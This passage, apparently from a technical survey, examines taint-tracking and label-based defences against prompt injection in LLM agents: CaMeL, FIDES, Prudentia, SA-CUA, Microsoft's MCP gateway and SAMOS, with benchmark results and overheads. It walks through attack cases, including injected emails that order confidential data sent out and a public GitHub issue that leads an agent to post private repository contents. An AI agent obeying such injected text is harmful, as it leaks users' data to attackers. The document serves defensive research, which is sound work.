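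SA-CUA makes an exception for such short values. It shows the planner any text that fully matches one of 24 patterns, such as a price, a date or a rating, unless that text could form a message with other visible cells in the same row or column. In a test on 160 hand-labelled screens, no untrusted free text reached the planner, but the exception revealed about 60% of the untrusted short values. The system also hid 62% to 77% of the trusted elements, depending on which model wrote the rules. A visible price cannot contain an instruction to the planner, but the seller who sets it can still influence which product the agent buys.

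### Checks that raise a value's label

Software can also endorse a value after checking it. Costa and colleagues mention a system that relabels a document as trusted if a classifier finds no prompt injection in it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. A classifier may miss an injection. It would also pass a false address for Bob, since a false address isn't an injection, and the address would then get the same label as one the user typed.

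Seip and colleagues require a "robust" endorsement, in which the value under examination cannot influence the standard it has to meet. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name `termcolor` in a forum post. Asking a second model whether the post is right would not be robust, because the post could argue for its own answer. SA-CUA works in three steps:

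1. A component that has not seen the candidate derives the expected value, or a small set of acceptable values, from trusted sources. These include the user's request, the planner model's own knowledge and a contact book.
2. Ordinary code compares the candidate with the expectation.
3. If they match, the system labels the candidate trusted and shows it to the planner.

An attacker can make this check fail but cannot make it accept an arbitrary value. However, a trusted source must already contain the answer or narrow it down. If a contact book can confirm Bob's address, the agent could have taken the address directly from it. The check is more useful when the trusted source supplies several acceptable answers and the untrusted text selects one.

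The researchers tested this on 78 tasks in which the attacker substitutes a value of the right type, such as the address of a lookalike sender. A limit on types would let all of these values through.

| Planner model | Agent | Tasks with a successful attack | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | unprotected | 43.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | CaMeL for computer use | 0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA | 0% | 50.9% |
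| GPT-5.6-Luna | unprotected | 38.5% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | CaMeL for computer use | 0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | SA-CUA | 0% | 69.2% |

SA-CUA completed about half of 99 harmless browsing tasks from another benchmark, while the unprotected agent completed over 90%. Some information has no independent source. For example, often only the seller describes the condition of a used laptop. The tests also treated GitHub as a reference for checking software, although anyone can publish there, so a convincing fake project could corrupt the expectation.

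Garby and colleagues restrict where in a program an endorsement can take effect. In their language, endorsing a secret password makes it trusted but leaves it secret. An endorsement inside a branch with an untrusted condition has no effect:

```
if "urgent" in email.body:
    address = endorse(address)       # address stays untrusted
```

Without this rule, the sender of the email could decide when the program trusts the address.

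### Risk tiers for tools

All the exceptions so far concern the data. A developer can also relax the check according to what the tool does. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers for CaMeL:

| Tier | Actions | Check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | reading public or openly shared data | basic check of origin | a request for a web page can carry a secret in its address |
| yellow | changes within the user's own files, such as moving one to a shared folder | short confirmation if an argument is untrusted | everyone with access to the folder can now read the file |
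| red | irreversible or externally visible actions, such as sending email or money | full check and multi-factor approval | the user may approve without looking |

They say similar tiers elsewhere preserved over 90% of legitimate workflows and blocked all simulated attacks. Their only source for this is a guide defining attribute-based access control from NIST, the US standards institute, and they did not test the tiers themselves.

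The policies that Costa and colleagues wrote for AgentDojo restrict 27 tools. Of these, 21 need a trusted context, including those that send money, delete files and change passwords. Five others, such as the tool for sending email, need either a trusted context or recipients who may read the data. The tool that adds people to a calendar event needs both. All other tools run freely. The looser rule for the five tools lets the agent finish more tasks but lets through some injected Slack messages.

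Classifying tools one at a time misses harm caused by a combination of calls. For example, reading a confidential file may be classified as green and moving a file as yellow, but doing both can expose the file's contents.

### Asking the user to endorse data

When no automatic exception applies, the agent can ask the user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* distinguishes approving a tool call from endorsing data. Suppose an email lists ten tasks, each of which needs a restricted tool. If the planner model reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the system labels it trusted, the planner's context stays trusted, and the agent carries out all ten tasks without asking again.

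The paper's agent, Prudentia, decides whether to ask for endorsement before opening a variable. It is instructed to ask if it predicts more than one restricted call afterwards. Otherwise, it opens the variable without asking, and the user approves the restricted call if there is one. In one office task, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Neither part needed a restricted tool, so Prudentia read the untrusted text and finished the task without asking the user for endorsement or approval.

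Prudentia does not offer declassification, the equivalent exception for secrets, which lets the user allow more people to receive private data. The paper argues that whether this is appropriate depends on the situation, so the user should judge each call that would send the data.

To compare agents, the paper counts how often they need a person. Let v(τ) be the number of calls in a run τ that fail the policy and therefore need approval. Prudentia's instructions count a request for endorsement as one intervention too. For n tasks, let τᵢ be the agent's run on task i and Sᵢ the set of runs that complete it. The two measures are

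human approvals = Σ v(τᵢ), over all i with τᵢ ∈ Sᵢ

TCR@k = |{i : τᵢ ∈ Sᵢ and v(τᵢ) ≤ k}| / n.

TCR@k is the share of tasks the agent completes with at most k approvals each. Suppose an agent completes one task without approvals, completes another with two, and fails a third after requesting five. Its TCR@0 and TCR@1 are both 1/3, and its TCR@2 is 2/3. Its approval count is two, because the paper assumes a person would have stopped the failed run and so excludes those five requests. An agent that fails often can therefore have a low approval count, so the count needs to be read together with the completion rate.

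### Prudentia's results

The next table gives averages over five runs of AgentDojo's tasks without attacks. The ordinary agent tracks no labels and asks before every consequential call. FIDES and Prudentia ask only when a call fails the policy.

| Model | Agent | Human approvals | Completed with at most one approval (%) | Completed with any number (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 59.4 | 63.1 | 72.2 |
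| GPT-4o | FIDES | 7.8 | 54.6 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 23.8 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| o3-mini | ordinary | 48.2 | 54.4 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini | FIDES | 18.8 | 60.8 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 16.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| o4-mini | ordinary | 48.6 | 62.9 | 70.1 |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 36.8 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 19.2 | 70.3 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5 | ordinary | 52.0 | 63.2 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | FIDES | 41.3 | 72.7 | 78.9 |
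| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 7.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The paper reports that Prudentia completes up to 9 percentage points more tasks than FIDES without approvals (with o3-mini) and needs up to 1.9 times fewer approvals (with o4-mini). The much larger gains with GPT-5 appear only in an appendix. With that model, Prudentia completed 15.6 points more tasks without approvals and needed 5.7 times fewer approvals, or about one approval for every eleven completed tasks.

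With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed fewer tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and it needed three times as many approvals. FIDES's approval count is low partly because it completed so few tasks.

The other test used WASP, a benchmark that hides injections in posts and issues on simulated copies of Reddit and GitLab. Here the researchers counted any attack that diverted the agent from its task as successful.

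| Model | Site | Attacks on the ordinary agent that succeeded (%) | Completed by the ordinary agent (%) | Completed by Prudentia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GitLab | 20.8 | 64.6 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4o | Reddit | 47.2 | 36.1 | 55.6 |
| o1 | GitLab | 29.2 | 62.5 | 85.4 |
| o1 | Reddit | 36.1 | 47.2 | 50.0 |
| o3-mini | GitLab | 14.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| o3-mini | Reddit | 61.1 | 25.0 | 58.3 |
| o4-mini | GitLab | 25.0 | 64.6 | 72.9 |
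| o4-mini | Reddit | 52.8 | 36.1 | 63.9 |

No attack on Prudentia succeeded in the WASP test, and it needed no human approvals, while the ordinary agent needed an average of between 1.0 and 3.7 per task. But the only user tasks in WASP are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and neither requires the agent to read untrusted text. The test therefore shows the benefit of hiding data but provides little evidence about endorsement. According to the paper, FIDES would probably perform about as well.

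### Is the usual comparison fair?

Studies of these defences usually compare a secured agent that never asks for human approval with an unprotected agent that may do anything. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that this compares an agent without human help to one with unlimited help. Real products, such as GitHub Copilot Chat, do ask for approval. Copilot Chat can read data on its own but needs the user's permission for other calls. With GPT-5, an agent that follows this rule completes 72.3% of AgentDojo's tasks if someone answers every request. Without human help, it completes only 35.1%, while FIDES completes 57.1%.

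The argument is convincing for anyone who would otherwise approve every consequential call, but it doesn't apply to users who switch approvals off. Their alternative is an agent that completes 72.3% of the tasks unattended and is open to attack, so the usual comparison correctly measures what these users give up for security. Approvals also catch mistakes unrelated to attacks, such as a misread request. The paper acknowledges that label tracking cannot replace approvals for this purpose, so a company that wants a person to confirm every payment would save no approvals on payments.

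### Approval fatigue and mistaken endorsements

Asking users fewer questions is valuable mainly because people stop reading questions that come too often. The evidence for this comes from software that predates agents built on language models. The Prudentia paper cites a 2016 article on security fatigue and a 2011 study of how clinicians respond to alerts, and Seip and colleagues cite a 2009 article on security fatigue. The tests of Prudentia and *Trident* did not measure how real users respond. Prudentia's tests counted the calls that would need approval and assumed that a person would allow the harmless ones and stop the rest. *Trident*'s comparison with other defences granted every request. Someone who has to approve three clicks for a single comment may plausibly stop checking them, but these studies do not show how quickly that happens or how many attacks get through as a result.

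Endorsement reduces the number of questions but lets each wrong answer do more harm. Suppose an attacker wrote the email with the ten tasks, and the seventh tells the agent to send a confidential budget to an outside address. A user who approves calls one by one sees that address in the seventh request and can refuse, but a user who skims the email and endorses it isn't asked again. The planner model then reads the instruction in a trusted context, and every later call that requires a trusted context passes.

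Mistakenly endorsing an attacker's email can also expose secrets, even though the endorsement changes only the email's integrity label. Under the policies in Prudentia's tests, a context labeled trusted can be enough to let the agent send data to people outside the data's list of readers, even if the instruction came from the attacker. Prudentia's evaluation did not include mistaken endorsements, so its result of zero successful attacks depends on users never making one.

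Endorsing less text, such as only the amount on an invoice, would limit the damage. But Prudentia is instructed to open the original fields, such as the whole body of an email, and never a value that the quarantined model extracted from them. How the text is displayed also matters, because an email may contain text that its reader cannot see. The paper leaves the design of endorsement prompts to future work and suggests showing the labels and origin of the data.

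*Trident* keeps the user's decisions narrower. Its prompt shows the exact call with the label of every argument, and an approval covers that call once. The user can also request a new rule for the current task. A model drafts the rule using only trusted inputs, and the user confirms it. Neither option can override the administrator's limits, and the monitor refuses calls outside them without asking the user. This stops a tired user from approving a payment to the account number in the caterer's email, but it also blocks the payment if the caterer really has changed banks, until someone updates the vendor record.

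## What does tracking cost in time, tokens and engineering work?

Taint tracking adds running time, extra use of language models and engineering work. Keeping and searching the record of where data came from takes very little time, but agents built like CaMeL took 7 to 14 times as long as unprotected agents in published tests. Someone also has to write labels and a policy for the tools the agents use, and maintain any data the policy relies on. For example, a rule that allows payments only to vendors on file works only while someone keeps the file up to date.

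### Keeping and searching the graph

In a dependency graph with V nodes and E edges, a search that visits each node once takes time proportional to V + E. Memory use grows with the length of the run.

Visiting each node only once makes a great difference when a program uses the same value twice:

```
x = 1
for i in range(30):
    x = x + x
```

The loop creates 30 new values, each with two links to the value before it, so the graph behind `x` has 31 nodes and 60 edges. The check described earlier remembers which nodes it has seen, and processes 31 values. A search without this memory would follow both links every time. It would process the last value once, the one before it twice, the next one four times, and the original 1 more than a billion times:

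1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2³⁰ = 2³¹ − 1 ≈ 2.1 billion.

At ten million values per second, that takes over three and a half minutes instead of a few millionths of a second. A planner is unlikely to write this loop, but a program has the same structure if each round passes both a draft and a summary of that draft to the next model call.

Repeated searches also add up. Suppose a program goes through 1,000 invoice lines, adds each to a running total and makes a tool call with the new total each time. The search before call number i visits about 2i values, so the searches make about a million visits in total. If the interpreter stores a joined label on every value instead, each check reads only one label per argument.

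Chinaei timed ARM's complete check on an Apple M4 Pro, and it took less than a millisecond in each of the three attack scenarios. A call to a language model takes from 100 milliseconds to several seconds, so the check adds at most about 1% to the time of a call. The graphs were small, with tens of tool calls and hundreds of pieces of data, and Chinaei warns against assuming the same speed for much longer histories. An interpreter that records every addition and string operation would also build a larger graph than ARM does.

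Tracking overhead mattered more in older taint trackers. TaintDroid carried labels through the instructions of a running phone app, so any extra work slowed the app directly. An agent's program may perform only a few dozen operations between model calls. Even if tracking increased the time for each of 50 operations from 1 microsecond to 100, they would take 5 milliseconds in total.

An audit after the run takes more computation per step but doesn't delay the run. NeuroTaint, the log-auditing system in *Ghost in the Agent*, took an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution. Its queries to a language model used 457 tokens on average.

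### How much slower are agents built like CaMeL?

Several groups have measured CaMeL's running time while testing their own defences. *AttriGuard* (2026) presents a defence that reruns the agent on a toned-down version of the untrusted text and blocks a tool call if the agent no longer makes it. In its AgentDojo tests, which included attacks, CaMeL took 165 seconds per task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 11.5 seconds for an unprotected agent. With Llama 3.3 70B, the times were 105 and 14 seconds. *ToolFence* (2026) presents a system that turns the user's request into a set of permitted actions and checks each tool call against it. The paper reports 81.7 seconds for CaMeL and 6.3 seconds without a defence, using Qwen3-max on 200 AgentDojo cases.

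Two other papers counted tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that providers charge for. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) used GPT-4o on AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) used 17 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer. The table shows CaMeL's use as a multiple of the unprotected agent's:

| Measured in | Model and tasks | Time | Input tokens | Output tokens |
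|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AttriGuard* | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo | 14.4 | 10.6 | 28.0 |
| *AttriGuard* | Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.9 |
| *ToolFence* | Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 12.9 | not given | not given |
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o, AgentDojo, mean | not given | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| *Indirect Prompt Injections* | GPT-4o, AgentDojo, median | not given | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* | 17 OSWorld tasks | not given | 1.6 | 34.8 |

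The GPT-4o figures differ from the 2.8 and 2.7 that *Indirect Prompt Injections* states for the median task because the paper's token counts do not give those ratios. The gap between mean and median suggests that a minority of tasks use far more tokens than the rest. That would fit an agent whose program usually works the first time but occasionally needs several rewrites.

In the OSWorld test, the agents with defences had up to five tries at each task, which inflates their totals. CaMeL's planner and quarantined models wrote 35 times as much as the unprotected agent, which is more than five tries alone can explain. Dividing by five still leaves about seven times as much output.

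The same test included FIDES, which used 51.7 million input tokens to CaMeL's 3 million. The 17 tasks cost $76.07 with FIDES and $5.40 with CaMeL, or about $4.47 and $0.32 per task. FIDES probably used more tokens because its planner runs in a loop, which sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text, a run of n steps sends n(n + 1)/2 times that amount. Adding five steps to a ten-step run to query a quarantined model would therefore more than double the input, from 55 times that amount to 120. A CaMeL-style planner avoids most of this by writing its whole program at once. The ratio between the two systems may be smaller for an agent that reads a few emails and makes two or three calls.

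Some defences have lower overhead, but they don't keep a record for every value. *AttriGuard* took a little under three times as long as an unprotected agent, and *ToolFence* reports that its own system took 1.63 times as long. Neither let through any of the standard AgentDojo attacks in its own tests. But attackers who could adapt their text to the defence over up to 200 attempts got past *AttriGuard* in 6.6% of 61 cases with Gemini and 9.8% with Llama.

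### Where the extra tokens come from

A CaMeL-style agent can make the ACME payment with two model calls, one to the planner model and one to the quarantined model, if the program itself produces the final message. An ordinary agent makes three calls, one to request the email, one to request the payment and one to write the answer. Tallam and Miller say that CaMeL's two models effectively double the number of model calls, but in this example they can reduce it.

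The number of calls grows when the program has to read many documents. Tallam and Miller cite one to two seconds per request for GPT-4, so ten emails, each with its own call, would take 10 to 20 seconds. An ordinary agent can read all ten at once. (An interpreter could start the ten calls together, since none depends on another, which would shorten the wait but save no tokens.)

The planner often uses more tokens than the quarantined models because it writes its program in advance and has to include code for situations that may never arise. An ordinary agent writes one short tool call at a time and gets the result before it writes the next. In the OSWorld test, CaMeL's planner produced about three times as many output tokens as all the calls to quarantined models combined, because its plans had to cover many possible states of the screen. If the program fails, the planner may have to write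 another, and *ToolFence* attributes CaMeL's long running times to this repeated code generation.

Tallam and Miller suggest storing plans for common requests, such as summarizing an inbox, and reusing them. This suits the two-model design because the planner sees only the request and the tool descriptions, so a stored plan contains nothing from earlier emails. The plan would have to be discarded when a tool changes. They also suggest using an ordinary parser instead of the quarantined model for structured data, although the parser's results are still untrusted. Tallam and Miller report that stored plans and parsers together cut tokens and waiting time by up to half in internal tests, which they do not describe.

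They also suggest putting many documents into one prompt, for example to extract the amounts from 100 receipts. This saves calls, but as with a batch of emails, one hostile receipt could change the amounts the model reports for the other 99.

Hiding data can also save tokens. Suppose an agent fetches a 5,000-token bug report and then takes eight more steps. If the report stays in the conversation, the main model processes it eight times, which uses 40,000 tokens. If the system keeps the report in a variable, a cheaper quarantined model may need to process it only once.

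These measurements all used older models. A better planner would need fewer retries, but it would still have to write a program before seeing the data.

### Describing what each tool returns

To write that program, the planner needs to have the format of a tool's output in advance. The ACME program refers to `email.body`, so it fails if the field in the mail tool's output is named `text`. An ordinary agent avoids this problem because it receives the output before using it.

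For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added the format of the results to every tool description in AgentDojo and in AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, because neither benchmark included it. They consider this a modest, one-time job for a developer, though someone has to repeat part of it whenever a tool's output changes.

Even with complete descriptions, most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. Sometimes the need for another tool call became clear only after the first result arrived. On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL's task completion rate was 21.6 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's, averaged over five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points. All security policies were switched off, so these drops come from planning ahead, not from refused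 calls.

### What Microsoft's gateway needs for each tool

Microsoft's prototypes show the engineering work in more detail. Most of them use MCP, the standard that Dromedary also uses to connect agents to tools. Microsoft puts the labels in a metadata field that MCP already provides in tool calls and results, so older clients that don't support labels can ignore them.

GitHub's MCP server can already send such labels if the client requests them with the header `X-MCP-Features: ifc_labels`. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Researchers demonstrated an attack on this server in which a stranger opens an issue in a public repository and asks for information from a private one. An agent working through the issues reads both repositories and posts the private information as a public comment. With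 labels, the agent's context is marked as untrusted and private once it has read both, and a policy can forbid posting in public from such a context.

GitHub's rule is easy to apply because the server has a record of which repositories are public. The rule is also coarse, because the agent would trust any outsider's text in a private repository, such as a customer's bug report that an employee pasted in.

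For servers that do not send labels, Microsoft has released a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools. To add a server, a developer supplies three things for each tool:

1. an output schema, which describes the structure of the results
2. a Python function that works out the labels of a result from the labels of the arguments
3. a policy, either newly written in the policy language Rego or chosen from a built-in set

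The difficulty of each part depends on the tool. For a tool that reads email, the function is the harder part to write because it has to identify which fields a stranger controls and who may read the message. The policy can allow every call. For a tool that sends money, the result is only a confirmation, so the function is simple, but the policy has to specify who may receive a payment and how large it may be.

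A company with 200 tools would need 600 such pieces. Tallam and Miller expect large organizations to have duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody reviews as a whole. They recommend writing rules in a declarative language such as Rego, and using shared modules for rules that many tools need, like one that keeps documents within the company.

In MCP, a tool's author can mark the tool as read-only, as destructive, or as having access to the outside world, and Microsoft suggests default rules based on these marks. A read-only tool with no outside access may always run. A read-only tool with outside access may run only if all its arguments are public, since even a search query can reveal a secret. A destructive tool may need the user's approval every time. These defaults save a lot of work, but they depend on the author marking the tool correctly, and they treat a payment to a known vendor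 the same as a payment to a stranger.

### A policy for Teams messages

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel is about 20 lines of Rego. In plain words, it does the following:

```
if the context is trusted:            allow
missing = channel members − people allowed to read the message
if nobody is missing:                 allow
otherwise:                            ask the user, listing who is missing
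```

Suppose an agent has read an untrusted web page and is about to post an announcement that only Ana and Ben may read. The first line does not apply because the context is untrusted. The gateway then requests the current list of channel members from the Teams server. If the channel contains Ana, Ben and Cleo, the missing set is {Cleo}, and the user has to decide whether Cleo may see the announcement. If the channel contains only Ana and Ben, the message is sent without asking the user.

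The policy depends on who is in the channel at that moment, which no label records. Microsoft had to extend Rego so that a policy can call read-only tools to look this up. The lookup adds a network request to the check, and it has to fail safely. If an error produced an empty member list, the check would find no unauthorized members and the message would be sent.

Such a policy needs other changes before it suits ordinary users. The sample question lists people by user ID, a long string of letters and digits. In a trusted context, the policy also allows any message to any channel, so a model that picks the wrong channel can post a secret there.

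### One context label in Microsoft's products

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for this kind of tracking, which users turn on by setting `FIDES_IFC=true`. Copilot keeps one context label, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call. So far, it enforces policies only for selected tools on GitHub's MCP server and does not support other MCP servers.

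Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has had a similar module, also experimental, since May 2026. A developer labels the data a tool returns and states what each sensitive tool accepts (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). For example, the developer can prevent a tool that writes files from running in an untrusted context, or a tool that posts public comments from running in a private one. If a call breaks a rule, the module blocks it or asks the user.

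A single context label is much easier to add to an existing product than a graph of values. It needs no special interpreter, and the model does not have to write programs.

The price is over-tainting. Microsoft gives the example of Alex, whose agent reads an email with sales figures from Priya and a question from Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures. The agent's reply to Marco gets the readers that both emails have in common:

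{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The system therefore stops the agent from sending the reply on its own, which prevents a leak if the reply mentions the figures. But a reply that says only "Thursday works for me" gets the same label. With a dependency graph, a reply computed only from Marco's email would keep the label {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could send it without asking.

A graph alone would not fix this in Copilot, because its model reads both emails before it writes the reply. The agent would also have to process the emails separately. The Agent Framework module partly does this by hiding untrusted results in variables by default, as FIDES does. This adds model calls, and the main model works from summaries instead of the original text.

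A single label also tells users less about why a call was blocked. The Agent Framework shows them the name of the tool and the label that caused the refusal, but not which email a particular argument came from. Microsoft lists better explanations as a possible improvement, along with relaxing labels when the agent shortens a long conversation. Relaxing them needs care, because a summary of untrusted text is also untrusted.

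The module's handling of missing labels is riskier, because it treats a tool's results as trusted and public if a developer forgets to label them. For example, if someone adds a web search tool without a label, an injected instruction on a web page enters a trusted context, and every check that depends on integrity passes without an error. Microsoft is considering treating unlabelled results as untrusted by default.

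### Labelling tools instead of data

Another way to reduce the work is to label each tool once and leave its data unlabelled. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) proposes a system called SAMOS that does this. Each tool gets one label for the confidentiality of what it reads and another for what it writes, each either high or low. A gateway keeps one label for the whole session. Optional entries describe what else the tool needs, such as certain network addresses or folders.

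Ntousakis describes how SAMOS handles the attack on GitHub's server. Reading the public issue gives the session a low label. When the injected instruction makes the agent try to open a private repository, SAMOS blocks it, so the secret never reaches the model. This is stricter than Microsoft's rule, which lets the agent read the private repository and stops it only when it tries to post in public. A developer who wants help with a public bug report may well need the agent to read private code, and SAMOS would block that too.

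A single label doesn't fit a tool that handles both public and confidential data. GitHub's `get_file_contents` can read public and private repositories, so neither "high" nor "low" is correct for it. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report the confidentiality of each result, which brings back labels on data, or splitting it into two tools, which requires the planner to choose the right one.

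Ntousakis says manual labelling is the main limitation, even in this simplified scheme, because different developers may label similar tools differently. Ntousakis hopes to generate the labels from the tools' code instead. SAMOS also tracks only confidentiality, so it would not detect a stranger's account number in a payment.

### When one agent calls another

Labels also have to be kept when data passes from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without security policies. An orchestrator passed tasks to one agent that read a database and another that sent messages. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outsider.

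The first two agents worked as intended, and their planner models never received the instruction. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request that the messaging agent send it. The messaging agent treated all of that text as its user's request, so its planner model read the hidden instruction and added an email to the outsider.

To fix this, the parent agent sends a plain instruction in one argument and any data in another, which the child's planner model cannot read. The interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool result, and it passes the data's history to the child agent.

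The team tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attack cases for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with the second channel. On AssetOpsBench, the channel reduced the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average. Developers also have to change the interface of every agent that another agent can call, and an agent from an outside supplier may not offer a second channel.

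### Keeping labels and policies current

Labels and policies can become outdated when a tool changes. Chinaei's monitor uses a simple check to detect changes, storing a fingerprint of each tool's input format at the first call and refusing later calls if the format is different. This catches a malicious server that alters a tool after gaining the user's trust, but it also blocks a tool whose format changes in a harmless update during a session.

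Such a test cannot detect a change in who can write the data. Suppose a contacts tool returns a notes field that only employees can edit, and the developer labels it as trusted. If the company later lets customers edit their own notes, the tool's format stays the same, so the fingerprint still matches and the agent still treats the field as trusted. Only someone who knows about both the label and the new setting would notice.
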